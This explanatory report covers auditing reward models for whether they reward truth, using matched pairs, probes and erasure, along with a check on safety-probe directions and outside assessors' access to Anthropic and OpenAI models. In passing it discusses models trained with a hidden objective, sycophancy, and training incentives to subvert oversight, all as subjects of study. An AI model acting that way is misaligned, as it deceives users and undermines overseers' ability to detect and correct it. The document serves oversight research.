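Matched pairs measure the total effect of replacing a true answer with a false one, and erasure helps to show how that effect arises. Suppose a second reward model scores true replies 1.5 points higher than false ones. The auditor erases truth from every token of the reply at a middle layer, and new probes trained at that layer and later ones all fail to recover it. The gap falls to 0.3. Erasing any one of 999 random subspaces instead, matched for rank and variance, leaves the gap between 1.3 and 1.6. Most of the gap therefore depends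 on information about truth that is linearly readable at that layer, or on something closely tied to it that the erasure also removed. An auditor who tests all 32 layers should require stronger evidence at each one, such as a p-value below 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. The smallest p-value possible with 999 controls is 0.001, so this test can meet that threshold.

The table gives the conclusions for the main combinations of results. A gap counts as near zero if its whole interval lies within the limit chosen in advance, and as clear if the interval excludes zero and extends beyond that limit. If the interval includes zero but extends beyond the limit, the auditor needs more pairs.

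| Probe on new data | Score gap in matched pairs | After erasure | What the auditor may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Near zero, small spread | Still near zero | The model encodes truth, and its score hardly depends on it for inputs like these |
| Succeeds | Near zero, large spread | Any result | There is no general penalty for falsehood, and training may favour false replies to many questions |
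| Succeeds | Near zero | Clear gap appears | Two opposite effects had cancelled out, or the erasure damaged something else |
| Succeeds | Clear | Shrinks far more than in the controls | The score probably uses truth in a form that is linearly readable at that layer |
| Succeeds | Clear | Unchanged | The score depends on truth by a route that the erasure missed, or the pairs differ in something else |
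| Fails | Clear | Not applicable | The probe missed information that affects the score, or the pairs differ in something else |
| Fails | Near zero | Not applicable | There is no sign that the model encodes or uses truth, though a better probe might find it |
| Any result | Any result | Refitted probe still reads truth | The erasure was incomplete, so an unchanged score says nothing about use |

If the probe fails at the final layer even though the replies' average rewards clearly differ, the auditor should suspect the probe first, because the reward head is also a linear readout of the same state and does separate the replies on average.

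These conclusions apply only to the kind of falsehood tested. A reward model that ignores wrong capital cities may still penalise wrong arithmetic, and tests on replies with a single wrong word are weak evidence of how it scores long answers in which one claim out of twenty is false.

### A necessity check for safety probes

Developers who want to use a probe's direction to suppress a behaviour as well as detect it need more than a reliable correlation. A necessity check proposed for safety probes in 2026 separates three uses of a direction: detecting the behaviour, steering it by adding or subtracting the direction, and silencing it by projecting the direction out of the hidden states. According to the proposal, developers usually test only detection and steering, which don't show that the model was relying on the direction.

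The supporting experiments tested refusal and sycophancy, using directions found by the difference of class means and by logistic regression. According to the proposal, every direction could detect and steer the behaviour, although it also lists an AUC of 0.49, no better than guessing, for one direction in a Mistral model. Silencing the behaviour by projecting out a direction was much less reliable. In Llama 3, removing the difference-of-means direction reduced sycophancy, but removing the logistic regression direction did not. In Gemma 2, removing the logistic regression direction reduced refusal, but removing the difference-of-means direction raised the refusal rate by 3 points.

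The proposed explanation is unmatched data, such as examples of refusal that are also longer or more formal. The check therefore computes the difference of means twice, the second time after removing the direction along which examples of the same class vary most. If the two versions have a cosine of at least 0.80, the check uses the first. Otherwise, it uses the second. It then projects the chosen direction out at every token and accepts it only if the behaviour rises or falls as expected and the 95 per cent interval for the change excludes zero. In Gemma 2, projecting out the second version moved the refusal rate by 17 points, as expected in sign. The check accepted the direction in 17 of 22 cases and raised an alarm in the other 5.

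The proposal states several limits. The tests covered only two behaviours and a few model families, later layers may restore what the projection removes, and the method finds only linear directions. The threshold of 0.80 was chosen and tested on the same data, and may not suit other behaviours. The check also lacks the refitted probes and random projections that the worked audit includes as controls, so neither an alarm nor a pass is conclusive.

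### Who can run such an audit

Anyone who can get scores from a reward model can measure the gap on matched pairs. Probes and erasure require access to its hidden states, which in practice usually means having the weights. Open reward models such as Skywork's and ArmoRM allow this, and the amount of computation is moderate. On one A100 GPU, Nadaf needed about 5 seconds to trace how a pair's score forms across the layers, and about 30 minutes to patch all 64 components. If that second figure is for a single pair, patching the 400 pairs in the worked audit would take about 200 hours. Nadaf notes that the proprietary reward models inside the leading companies' training pipelines are closed to all such tools.

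The study by Marks and colleagues gives some idea of how much access helps an auditor. They asked four teams to investigate their model without telling them what it had been trained to do. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and didn't find the objective. Because that team lacked both the weights and the data, the result can't show which mattered more. The teams studied a policy, and nobody appears to have run a similar exercise on a reward model.

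In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced agreements that give outside assessors more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Сизов reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) that METR staff have roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. If those teams can open the company's reward models, METR presumably can too, but neither source mentions reward models.

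OpenAI's agreements are more specific. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the access that each will get:

- Apollo Research gets selected models and training checkpoints, training data, and records of interventions in training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists among its questions whether training gives models an incentive to subvert oversight. Reward models help to create such incentives, so this assessment has the clearest reason to ask for them.
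- METR can sample from checkpoints of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and read the transcripts and monitoring records. Sampling gives outputs, which are not enough for a probe.
- Goodfire will analyse the internals of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and debug training.
- Transluce gets six weeks with a handful of models, including their raw reasoning, and with selected alignment evaluations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that this is not comparable to employee-level access.

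None of these four descriptions mentions reward models. "Training checkpoints" could include them. Transluce can ask for more access, though OpenAI may refuse, and Transluce will publish its requests and the access it received. Some rewards may come from exact checkers or from language models that write out their verdicts. These graders have no reward head to compare with a concept's direction, but an assessor could still test them with matched pairs.

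Restrictions on publication could also keep an auditor of a proprietary reward model from reporting the details readers need. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, although METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Under similar restrictions, readers might learn that the gap for false claims was "small" but not learn β or how far training went. They would need both to work out whether the gap would multiply the odds of a false claim by 1.6 or by 55.
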